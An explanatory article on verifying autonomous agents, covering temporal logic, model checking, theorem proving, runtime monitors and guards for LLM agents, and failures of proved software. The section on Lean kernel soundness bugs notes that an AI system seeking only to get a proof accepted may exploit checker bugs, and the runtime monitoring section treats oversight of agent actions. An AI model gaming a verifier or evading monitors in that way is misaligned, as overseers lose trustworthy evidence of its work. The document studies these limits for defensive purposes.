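# Formal and Informal Verification of Autonomous Agents: When Proof Is Required and When It Is Not Feasible

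## What does it mean to verify an agent, formally or informally?

Verifying an autonomous agent means determining whether it behaves as its specification requires. Formal verification proves mathematically that the agent, or a model of it, satisfies the specification. In informal verification, people judge whether the agent does so from evidence such as design reviews, tests, simulations and trial use, without a proof. Research on agent verification grew from the late 1990s, as software agents took over parts of industrial control, where one faulty decision could start a fire at a chemical plant. It has grown again now that agents built on language models write code, send email and move money.

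### Agents, autonomy and a payments assistant

Researchers have never agreed on what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that it persists among the leading AI companies. OpenAI's definition emphasizes independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's emphasizes language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A broad definition works best for verification: an agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, which just about includes a thermostat.

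An LLM agent is an agent whose actions, usually calls to software tools, are chosen by a large language model. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying such agents, uses a stricter definition that excludes chatbots without tools. It requires a system to keep state between interactions, make multi-step plans, call outside tools, and act without a person approving every step.

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, so developers can run the same model at any of five levels by changing the user's role. This matters for verification because a person who approves every payment is already checking the agent, though sometimes inattentively. Without that approval, the check has to come from evidence gathered beforehand or a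 program that monitors the agent while it works.

A good example to keep in mind comes from Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*. An assistant acts for a user through tools, one of which sends an email and another of which transfers money. It has three rules:

1. **Privacy:** never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
2. **Cap:** never let one day's transfers to any one recipient add up to more than a fixed amount.
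3. **Revocation:** after the user revokes access, send nothing further.

These are nearly a specification, meaning a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Getting from "nearly" to "precise" takes some work. For the cap, Ray keeps a running total for each recipient *k* and day *w*, and permits a transfer of amount *v* only if

spent(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ *c*,

where *c* is the cap. A trusted clock supplies the day, since an agent that supplied its own date could restart the total. No comparable formula exists for "contains personal data", which someone or something has to judge.

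### The right system and the right specification

Suppose an engineer proves that the assistant never sends more than 500 dollars in a single payment. The assistant could still send 500 dollars to each of forty recipients in one afternoon, costing the user 20,000 dollars. The user would be right to complain even though the proof is correct, because the proof limits the size of each payment but not the total.

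Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether the specification is what people need. In 1984, Barry Boehm described this as the difference between building the product right and building the right product, a phrasing software engineers still repeat. Some workplaces use the two words as synonyms, so an agent reported as "validated" may only have been tested.

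Proof can help only with verification. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, warn that even a sound proof tool gives false assurance when the formula it checks misstates the requirement. The tool has no access to what the user meant. Finding that out takes interviews, prototypes and trial use, which are informal even when the rest of the project is mathematical.

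### Safety and liveness

The kind of requirement also limits what a check can show. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided program properties into two types that need different proof techniques. A safety property, such as the cap, requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the assistant eventually sends a confirmation after every payment.

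Safety and liveness properties differ in what it takes to catch a violation. A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and their results. If it contains transfers of 300 and 250 dollars to the same recipient on the same day, the assistant has broken a 500-dollar cap, and no later action can undo that. If it contains a payment and then a week without a confirmation, the liveness property has not been violated, because the confirmation could still come.

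*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of infinite executions. A system has the property if all its executions are in the set.

- *P* is a safety property if every execution outside *P* has some finite beginning *α* such that *αβ* is outside *P* for every continuation *β*. The damage happens at an identifiable point and is beyond repair.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning *α* has some continuation *β* such that *αβ* is in *P*. There is always still hope.

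They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a program is usually considered correct if it never stops with a wrong answer (safety) and does eventually stop (liveness).

All three of the assistant's rules are safety properties, so an assistant that never sends or pays anything obeys them. The newsletter Computer Things notes that any system that does nothing violates no safety property. So a list of prohibitions, however well enforced, does not describe a useful agent. A common workaround is to replace the liveness property with a deadline. "Send a confirmation within one minute" is a safety property, because a recorded minute without a confirmation is enough to establish a violation.

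### Six methods

The main methods run roughly from the least formal to the most.

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | Designs, code, prompts or old traces, and expert readers | A list of suspected faults and the readers' opinion |
| Testing | The running agent and chosen inputs, with the results expected | A pass or a fail for each input |
| Simulation | The agent and an artificial environment that reacts to it | Traces of what the agent did in the situations that arose |
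| Runtime monitoring | Events from an actual run, and a property to check | A verdict on that run so far |
| Model checking | A model of the system and a formally stated property | Confirmation that no reachable state violates the property, or a counterexample |
| Theorem proving | A description of the system and a specification, both in logic, usually with human guidance | A proof that a computer has checked, or an unfinished attempt, which settles nothing |

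The first three methods are informal. Inspection now has an automated counterpart, in which a second language model reads the agent's plan and criticises it. Dantas and colleagues count this as verification but note that it offers no formal guarantee. The criticism takes little effort to obtain, but it is best treated as a reader's opinion.

Model checking and theorem proving are formal methods, and their results cover every behaviour of the model or description they are given, including behaviours nobody thought to try. Lamport's standard for a formal proof is that it has enough detail, in a precise enough system, for a computer to check it. He also wrote of "informal proofs", rigorous arguments meant to convince a sceptical human reader. These are still proofs and have little in common with informal verification.

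The timing of a check matters as well as its method. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and classed 15 as checking before the agent acts, 8 during the run and 6 afterwards. A check made afterwards is useful for audits, but it cannot undo a completed action such as a transfer.

### Why runtime monitoring falls on both sides

Runtime monitoring is hard to classify as formal or informal because it examines actual runs, as testing does, but can use formal logic to do so. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) describes the formal version, in which an engineer writes the property φ in a formal language and a tool automatically translates it into a monitor. The monitor checks whether the observed run *w* belongs to the set of runs that φ allows. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report from a European research network, calls this kind of monitoring a "lightweight, yet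 rigorous, formal method".

A programmer can also write a monitor by hand, without a formal specification. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, built a system that accepts both kinds of monitor and illustrates it with an agent that responds to computer incidents by collecting diagnostics, saving a checkpoint, applying a repair and sending a report to an outside party. One monitor uses temporal logic, a logic of order and time, to require approval and a recent checkpoint before any repair. The other is ordinary code that checks the report's destination and contents. In a controlled experiment, Ferrando removed parts of the monitoring and found that the chosen requirements needed both kinds. The temporal monitor counts as a formal method, but the handwritten one is careful programming unless someone proves its code correct.

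Even a formal monitor's verdict covers only a single run. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) explains that monitoring gives weaker overall guarantees than model checking because it explores only part of what a system can do. The verdict also depends on what the monitor can observe. Ferrando proves that if two histories look identical to a monitor but require different verdicts, no monitor with that view can always be right. A monitor that received the amounts of the assistant's transfers but not the recipients could not apply the cap, whatever logic its authors used. A monitor also cannot rely on a model's statement that someone has approved an action, because that statement is not evidence of approval.

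A runtime guard is a monitor that checks each proposed action and can block or replace it before it takes effect. If every action has to pass through the guard, it may again be possible to verify a claim about all runs.

### Rules that people can read, and learned numbers

Which of the six methods an engineer can use depends heavily on what makes the agent's decisions. If the payments assistant were a rule-based agent, it might pay an invoice whenever the invoice matches an order and paying it would keep the running total within the cap. Lassiter and Bent describe the simplest design of this type as a set of condition-action rules with no internal picture of the world. An engineer can read every rule, write down the states the agent can be in, and give the result to a model checker, but the agent can handle only situations its designers considered in advance. Verification can also still be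 hard when a system contains many simple agents, because together they can produce behaviour that isn't apparent from any single agent's rules.

An LLM agent could be given the same job with the instruction "settle this month's invoices". Its decisions come from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no line of code corresponds to "pay if under the cap". It also has far more to decide. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) notes that, unlike a traditional software interface, an agent decides which tools to call, what arguments to pass to them, and what to disclose in natural language.

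Checking a plan before execution requires the whole plan, which Dantas and colleagues define as a finite sequence of actions (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ). Many LLM agents choose *a*₂ only after seeing the result of *a*₁, so they have no complete plan to prove anything about beforehand. For example, if a supplier replies that an invoice was a mistake, the rest of the month's work may change. A check during the run can examine each action before it is executed, but it can't examine actions that the model has yet to generate.

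Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, concludes that a language model's reasoning is too opaque for formal verification before deployment to be practical. He adds that the models behave differently from run to run and that their makers keep updating them. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a further problem for buyers in military staff work, who receive the model as a finished component and cannot retrain it. This leaves engineers with control over the interface between the agent and the systems it acts on.

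That is an obstacle to proving how the model reasons, but less clearly to proving what the agent does. The assistant's three rules concern emails, transfers and a revocation, all visible at the interface, and none refers to the model's reasons. Ferrando makes the same distinction, treating the model as a sealed component whose outward behaviour a monitor can still check.

### The common view

The usual advice is to choose a verification method according to how much harm the agent could do. Informal methods are enough for an agent that can do little harm, such as one that checks whether an organisation's computers have valid software licences. For an agent whose errors could kill someone, damage the environment or lose a great deal of money, designers and regulators prefer to use proof where they can and informal methods for the rest. Part of the reason is that proof takes skills and time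 that many teams lack, and a harmless agent does not justify the effort.

Grading agents by the harm they can do is sensible, but whether proof is available depends on how engineers built them, and an agent that can do serious harm may be built in a way that rules out proof. The payments assistant, for example, can lose its user money, and a neural network makes its decisions.

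## How is an agent's behaviour proved correct?

The usual way to prove something about an agent is model checking. An engineer describes the agent and its surroundings as a finite set of states, with a starting state and rules for moving from each state to the next, and writes the required property in temporal logic. A program called a model checker then searches every state reachable under those rules for a violation of the property. A completed search that finds no violation proves that the model has the property. If the checker does find a violation, it returns the path that led to it, called a counterexample.

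Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators for time. The two that matter most are □, read "always", and ◇, read "eventually". The formula □*p* means that *p* holds now and at every later moment, and ◇*p* means that *p* holds now or at some later moment. Engineers can nest them. The payments assistant's duty to confirm every payment becomes

□(paid → ◇confirmed),

which means that whenever a payment goes out, a confirmation comes then or later. The simplest safety properties have the form □¬bad, where ¬ means "not", and the simplest liveness properties have the form ◇good.

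### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose an agent fills a tank whose level runs from 0 to 4, where 4 is a spill. At each step the agent reads a sensor and decides whether to run the pump, which raises the level by one. The sensor reports the level at the previous step. The requirement is □(level ≤ 3).

What happens next depends on both the level and the reading, because the agent acts on the reading. A state is therefore a pair (level, reading), and there are 5 × 5 = 25 of them. From the state (*x*, *r*), pumping leads to (*x* + 1, *x*) and not pumping leads to (*x*, *x*), since the old level becomes the new reading. The table shows three versions of the agent, each starting from an empty tank. In the last version the sensor is two steps behind, so the state also includes the level one step ago.

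| Step | Pump while reading is below 3 | Pump while reading is below 2 | Below 2, sensor two steps behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 0) pump | (0, 0) pump | (0, 0, 0) pump |
| 1 | (1, 0) pump | (1, 0) pump | (1, 0, 0) pump |
| 2 | (2, 1) pump | (2, 1) pump | (2, 1, 0) pump |
| 3 | (3, 2) pump | (3, 2) stop | (3, 2, 1) pump |
| 4 | (4, 3) spill | (3, 3) stop | (4, 3, 2) spill |

The first rule would stop the pump at 3 if the sensor were up to date. Because the sensor lags, it still reads 2 when the tank holds 3, so the agent pumps once more. The model checker returns the first column as its counterexample.

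Under the second rule, the state (3, 3) leads only to itself, so the search ends after finding five states, none with a level above 3. This proves the requirement for runs of any length, because no run ever leaves those five states. But the proof depends on the one-step lag, and the last column shows the same rule failing with a slower sensor. In general, if the agent pumps while the reading is below *T* and the sensor is *d* steps behind, the level settles at *T* + *d*. The rule is safe only if *T* + *d* ≤ 3.

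Each state so far has had a single successor, so one simulated run would have found the same spills. An exhaustive search becomes useful when a state can have several successors. Suppose someone can draw one unit from the tank at any step. Under the "below 2" rule with a one-step lag, the number of reachable states rises from five to ten, with infinitely many possible runs through them. The level is not 4 in any of the ten states, so the requirement holds whatever the person does.

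The extra choice does break a liveness property, ◇(level ≥ 2). If someone draws off each unit as the pump adds it, the tank stays at (0, 0) forever. No finite trace can show that a liveness property fails, but a model checker can still find a violation. An endless run through finitely many states must return to one of them, so the counterexample is a loop. The property holds if the engineer adds the assumption that people eventually stop drawing from the tank.

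### Putting the decisions in a separate agent

A real aircraft's position, speed and fuel pressure vary continuously, so it has infinitely many possible states. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) therefore model check only the part of the system that makes high-level decisions. An autopilot can fly an unmanned aircraft to a chosen destination by itself. A separate program, which they call a rational agent, intervenes only to choose another destination or handle something unexpected. It works mostly from yes-or-no facts, such as whether a sensor value has passed a threshold, so it has far fewer states to search. They leave the autopilot to mathematical analysis and simulation, and the hardware to tests in real conditions.

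A rational agent has explicit reasons for its choices. Most designs follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of humans as planners. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and the world, and they may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. In the program, all three are data that an engineer can inspect. The programmer also supplies plans, each with a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of things to do. The tank agent might have this one:

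Goal(fill) : Belief(level below 3) ← Action(pump)

When the agent has the goal of filling the tank and believes the level is below 3, it runs the pump.

Extra operators, such as **B** for "the agent believes that", let the properties to be checked refer to beliefs and intentions as well as events. *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (2025) adds belief, preference and intention to a standard temporal logic, proves that the result is still decidable, and gives a model checking algorithm.

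Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) explain the technique in detail in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. Their checker runs the agent's actual code, which removes the risk that the model and the code differ but makes the search much slower. They first list every input the agent could receive. During the check, a stand-in for the world supplies these inputs at random, and the checker explores every outcome of each random choice. The agent's environment is therefore unrestricted and includes some situations that would probably never arise, such as the driver braking and accelerating at the same time in their cruise-control example.

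### What the case studies proved

In the simplest case, a robot searches a collapsed building for a survivor. Dennis and colleagues represent the building as a grid of nine squares. They proved that if the robot believes it can leave, then it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. They also proved that if it never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. Neither result needs any assumption about how the building affects the robot's sensors. To prove that the robot actually finds the person, they had to assume that its sensors are accurate, its motors work and the person stays still. If the person can move, the proof fails because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time.

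Their satellite agent had already been through simulation and physical testing, but the check still exposed gaps in its plans, for example when a thruster the agent had repaired reported another fault. They added plans to cover these cases. They then proved that, if the agent always gets a route when it asks for one and following the route always works, the satellite will eventually believe it is holding its position. Fisher and colleagues describe another bug found this way, where the agent could try to move a satellite to two places at once.

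For an unmanned aircraft, they took three of the rules that human pilots follow:

- Turn right if another aircraft is approaching head-on and there is a danger of collision.
- Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- Do not taxi without permission.

They translated each rule into a formula about the agent's beliefs and proved that the agent satisfies it. The taxiing rule, for instance, became "whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance". Writing the rules in logic can also reveal conflicts between them. As originally worded, the first two give opposite instructions to aircraft that meet head-on beside an aerodrome. The formal version of the second rule covers only turns made as part of navigation. Three rules are a very small part of what a pilot has to know, so the study is far from proving that the aircraft flies as well as a person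 would.

### Choices, beliefs and the world

All of these results are about what the agent chooses, given what it believes. Dennis and colleagues replace the usual safety requirement □¬bad with □**B**¬bad, which they read as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". (Strictly, the formula asks for more, since it requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening.)

The tank shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the agent uses the plan above and believes whatever the lagging sensor reports. Then

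□(pump → **B**(level below 3))

is true, because the agent never pumps unless it believes the level is below 3. A model checker would prove it, and the tank would still overflow at step 4.

Fisher and colleagues accept this limit for two reasons. First, nobody can model the world exactly, so a proof about real outcomes depends on assumptions about the world. Their method states those assumptions as separate formulas, so readers don't have to look for them in a simulator's code. Second, they would judge an agent much as people judge each other. A person behaves safely if they consider the information they have and competently make the safest choice they can see. Aircraft certification already assumes that a pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, and engineers can check that assumption for a rational agent.

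The comparison with a pilot is fair for deciding who or what was at fault. It is less helpful for predicting whether anyone will be hurt, because an agent with a wrong belief can crash an aircraft just as one that makes bad decisions can. The people who analyse the agent's sensors and control systems still have to show that its beliefs are accurate enough.

### What theorem proving adds

Sometimes a theorem prover can supply the missing part. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a car with adaptive cruise control. Another team had already used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, to establish how much distance a car must keep from the one in front, given both cars' speeds, braking and reaction times. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tries to drive at the speed limit, and model checked that it accelerates only when it believes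 the distance is safe. The theorem about motion can be combined with the result about the agent's decisions as long as the car calculates the safe distance correctly.

Theorem proving derives the specification by logical steps that a computer checks. It does not have to visit states one at a time, so a single proof can cover infinitely many of them. For example, take a tank of any height, a sensor one step behind, and an agent that pumps while the reading is below *T*. Two statements are true of the empty tank and remain true after every step:

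- The level is at most one above the reading. The new reading is the old level, and the pump adds at most one to that.
- The level is at most *T* + 1. The agent pumps only if the reading is at most *T* − 1, so the level is at most *T* before pumping and *T* + 1 afterwards. If the agent does not pump, the level does not rise.

This proves the result for every threshold at once, whereas a model checker would need a new search for each. Statements that remain true after every step are called invariants. A person often has to find the right ones, but computers can do much of the remaining work. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) describes a proof in KeYmaera that a ground robot does not collide with fixed or moving obstacles, in which 85% of the steps were automatic.

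### What probabilities add

Ordinary model checking treats rare and common events the same way, since either can provide a counterexample. Suppose the tank's pump is faulty, and at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it runs when the agent has switched it off. Every rule then has a counterexample, including "never pump", so the results are correct but give an engineer little help in choosing between rules.

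Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely the violation is. Under the "below 2" rule with a one-step lag, the tank settles at level 3, and the chance of a spill during the next 100 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The engineer can compare this figure with a limit, or with the figure for a more cautious rule. Dennis and colleagues hoped to prove similar results about their own agents, for example that an agent whose sensors and actions are each 98% reliable has a 97% chance of never believing that things have gone wrong.

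The calculation is exact, but its inputs are usually estimated from measurements, and poor estimates give a poor answer. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a team that ran small simulations of a pilotless aircraft to estimate the probabilities for its formal model.

### Which methods researchers use

Of the 63 papers on autonomous robots in the survey by Luckcuck and colleagues, 32 used model checking, three used theorem proving and three used runtime monitoring. Of the 41 papers that specified properties, 27 used temporal logic to do so. According to the survey, model checking is popular because it is automatic and because "we checked every state" is easy to explain to people with no training in formal methods. Theorem provers are generally harder to learn.

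Research on agent software as a whole shows a similar preference. Among 231 studies published up to about 2017, model checking and related techniques were the most common approach (44%), followed by testing and debugging during development (17%). About half of the studies verified agents at the design stage. These figures describe what researchers have tried, not what companies do before releasing a product.

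### State explosion

The main obstacle to model checking is state explosion, in which the number of states multiplies with every component added to the model. One tank with a lagging sensor has 25 possible states, so ten such tanks have 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion.

Checking the satellite agent took far more states and time once its thrusters could fail. With no thruster failures, Dennis and colleagues needed 33 states and 10 seconds for a check on an ordinary laptop. When they allowed one thruster to fail, a comparable check took 2,890 states and about seven minutes. With three thrusters that could fail, checking a weaker property took 16,609 states and an hour and 19 minutes. They could not check the stronger property for three thrusters because the model became too large to build in a reasonable time. Memory can also run out. Luckcuck and colleagues report that checking a domestic robot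 needed about 10 gigabytes for each safety property.

Engineers can shrink the search in several ways. If the agents are identical, the checker can record how many are in each state and ignore which ones they are. For ten identical tanks, this reduces 95 trillion states to about 131 million. Engineers can also check each agent separately and combine the results by logic, as Dennis and her co-workers did with two rescue robots, one that searches and one that lifts rubble. To link the two results, they explicitly assumed that messages from one robot always reach the other.

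A third option is to use a coarser model. If the coarse model allows everything the real system can do, a proof that nothing bad happens in the model also holds for the system. But a counterexample may describe something the real system could never do. Engineers can also leave out some inputs or restrict when the inputs change, but then the proof doesn't cover the cases they removed. The satellite checks, for example, let the inputs change only when the agent acted.

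### Any number of agents

All of these remedies assume a known number of agents. In an online auction or a swarm of robots, agents can join and leave while the system is running, so their number isn't known in advance. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that verifying such systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always correctly determine whether a given system has a given property expressed in their logic.

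The proof shows that an open system can imitate a lossy counter machine, a simple computer whose memory consists of counters that may lose value at any moment. The agents store the counters' values, and the environment keeps track of what the machine is doing. A counter goes up when an available agent starts storing a unit of it, and if no agent is available, the machine waits for one to join. When an agent storing a unit leaves, the counter loses that unit. An algorithm that could verify every open system could therefore decide whether any lossy counter machine always halts, whatever state it starts from. Earlier work had proved that no algorithm can do that.

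Verification can be undecidable even when no agents join or leave during a run. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016) found this for systems that must work for every possible number of agents, when the properties to be checked concern what groups of agents can bring about.

Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but many particular systems can still be verified. Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio (2015) showed in *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems* that an open system can be reduced to a finite model under certain conditions. Kouvaros and colleagues identified a decidable class in which an agent's next state may depend on which actions the others take, but not on who takes them or how many do. If three agents perform *a*, *b* and *a*, only the set {*a*, *b*} matters. Their method gives each agent two extra states, "not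 yet joined" and "already left", and then uses an existing procedure for systems in which no agent joins or leaves.

A test of this approach used robots moving along a short track, a problem much like the tank's. Each robot's position sensor can be wrong by one unit, and the robot must stop at position 2 or 3 without entering position 4. The tool built a model with about 1.5 million reachable states in 30 seconds and proved the required properties for any number of robots.

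Some systems outside this class have a cutoff, which is a number of agents large enough to produce every behaviour that a bigger group could, so checking groups up to that size is enough. Kouvaros and his co-workers applied a procedure of this kind, which does not always give an answer, to trains that share a tunnel controlled by a signal. They proved that two trains are never in the tunnel together, but also found that a red signal does not always turn green again. If a train leaves the system while inside the tunnel, the signal never registers its exit and stays red for ever.

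## What can a proof miss, and what does it cost?

A proof about an agent rests on assumptions that the proof itself does not establish. They are of four kinds:

- The specification expresses what people want.
- The environment behaves as the model describes. The proof that the tank never overflows, for example, assumed a sensor exactly one step behind.
- The hardware carries out the program's instructions correctly.
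- The proof tools work. The checker must reject false proofs, and the compiler must not change what the program does when it translates the source code for the processor.

Engineers have used formally verified software long enough to learn which assumptions fail in practice. Their evidence comes from data storage, encryption and file compression. It is relevant to agents because an agent's code relies on the same kinds of components.

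### Bugs in proved software

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three proved systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, using a protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages) that programmers often get wrong. The researchers found 16 bugs, but none in the proved protocols. Bug reports from one year for four similar unproved systems included 12 protocol errors. The comparison is rough, since the unproved systems do much more and have far more users, but it suggests that the proofs prevented errors in the parts they covered.

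Eleven of the 16 bugs were in or around the connecting code, usually a few hundred lines that link the proved part to the network and the disk, where assumptions about the environment were wrong. Verdi's developers assumed that the operating system would always deliver a client's request in one piece, and the server crashed when it received half of one. Verdi also deleted its old snapshot of the data before the new one was on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Another bug crashed a server when a second server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function responsible came from proved code, but the proof did not cover memory use.

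Three bugs were in the proof tools. IronFleet's build program reported success whenever the prover crashed, and the copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet could not start because someone had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. Together, these mistakes let any program pass, including one that asserted a falsehood. The last two bugs were in specifications.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the good record of the proved parts to redundancy. One mistake in the code is enough to make an unproved component fail, but a proved component fails only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, happens to hide the first.

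More recent cases follow the same pattern. In November 2025 the engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, an encryption library from the company Cryspen, produced different keys on different computers from the same starting value. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) traces the fault to substitute code that libcrux ran on processors lacking a special instruction for one step of the calculation. Nobody had proved this code correct, and it passed on the wrong values. The processors worked as designed, and the mistake was assuming that the substitute code did the same job as the missing instruction.

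Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unproved code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, among them a wrong constant and a wrong rule for multiplication. In February, before Kobeissi finished his count, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's proved code. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a wrong constant in a specification invalidates the proof, but the code that runs may still be right.

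The specification may also be wrong. Bhargavan reports that in nine years of HACL\*, an older proved library used in Firefox and Linux, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code as well as the proofs.

The cleanest test is of lean-zip, a file compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an engineer describes removing the theorems and setting another AI agent to attack the code. The attack relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of random or damaged inputs. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the proved code. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

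- A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes of data crashed the program. The code that reads the file's header had no proofs at all.
- A request for a huge block of memory produced a block of about 23 bytes, which the program then overfilled. This bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, so it affected far more than lean-zip.

### When the checker accepts a false proof

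A small core of Lean's checker, called the kernel, examines every step of a proof. If the kernel is correct, mistakes in most of the surrounding software can't get a false proof accepted. In July 2026, Lean's maintainers fixed two kernel bugs within a week. Either bug would have let a malicious program "prove" any statement. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a researcher found the first with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

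Ramana Kumar used the second bug to publish an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. He made it with AI assistance, according to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The false disproof also passed Nanoda, an independently written checker (Brossard 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*). Nanoda did not share the kernel's bug, but according to Lean, Kumar had combined that bug with an unrelated one in Nanoda. Two independent checkers are still better than one, though someone who wants to fool both can look for a separate bug in each. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects more of this, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

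Another case, from September, did not need a kernel bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its definition in Lean's logic. Anything follows from a contradiction, so this mismatch allowed a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof relied on an option that tells Lean to trust compiled code. Lean lists that option among a proof's assumptions, so a careful reader would have noticed it.

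An honest author is unlikely to run into bugs like these. They matter more when an AI system writes the proof and its only goal is to get the proof accepted, because a bug in the checker may be easier to find than a real proof.

### A true proof of the wrong thing

Developers can fix a faulty checker. If the specification is wrong, every tool can work perfectly and the result will still mislead. Take the payments assistant's duty to confirm every payment, written earlier as

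□(paid → ◇confirmed).

Suppose the assistant makes ten payments and then sends one confirmation, for the last of them. After each payment a confirmation does eventually arrive, so the formula is true and a model checker will prove it. Nine suppliers have heard nothing. A correct formula has to give each payment *i* its own confirmation:

□(paid(*i*) → ◇confirmed(*i*)) for every *i*.

The rule about revocation can be formalized wrongly in a similar way. An engineer might write "after the user revokes access, send nothing further" as □(revoked → ¬send). If "revoked" is true only at the moment when the user presses the button, this formula forbids sending at that moment but allows it a second later. An assistant that ignores the revocation almost entirely can therefore have a valid proof that it satisfies the formula. The intended rule is □(revoked → □¬send), which differs by one symbol.

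The same thing happened in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so IronFleet's programmers wrote code to ignore repeated requests, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn this feature off, and the program still passed verification. A payments system with this flaw would pay some invoices twice. IronFleet's developers didn't accept that the omission was a bug, because they had never understood the requirement to include ignoring repeated requests.

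Lean-zip's main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file smaller than a gigabyte. A pair of programs that leave every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so it is not enough on its own. Lean-zip also has proofs about the compression method itself.

One way to look for such gaps is to break the program on purpose and see whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues did this with a tool that automatically disables pieces of code. If the proof still succeeds, the specification probably doesn't cover the disabled code. Another way is to prove consequences of the specification and check whether they are acceptable. The same researchers combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single "add one" request could leave the counter at any value. Both methods need a person who can recognise an unacceptable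 result.

### Translating plain language into logic

The people who know what an agent should do usually can't write temporal logic. Language models can translate for them, and the accuracy of those translations has changed a lot in two years.

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (*Planetarium*, 2024) tested translation into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem has a starting situation and a goal, and a separate program, the planner, finds the actions that lead from one to the other. The tasks were simple, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms. Because a goal can have many correct translations, they built an algorithm that adds everything the goal implies, turns the result into a graph of objects and relations, and compares the graph's structure with that of a reference answer.

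Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% were problems that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right task. In about 70% of cases, a planner could have found a correct plan for the wrong problem. The best model with extra training on translation described the right task 34.2% of the time. Some of the errors came from declaring types of object, which is common in published examples but was not allowed in two of the three sets of tasks. The models' scores rose sharply when the researchers ignored this mistake.

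In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave newer models about 60 Planetarium problems. They allowed each model up to two repairs after feedback from automatic checks. The table shows their results for prompts without worked examples next to the 2024 figures.

| Model | Year of test | Correct at first attempt | Correct after repair |
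| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 24.8% | not tested |
| Gemma 2 27B, with extra training | 2024 | 34.2% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2026 | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 96.7% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, did poorly, which suggests that the test itself has not become easy. Specification is no longer the bottleneck for strong models on simple tasks with clear descriptions, although Dantas and colleagues still used the 2024 figures in 2026 when they called it the bottleneck for LLM agents.

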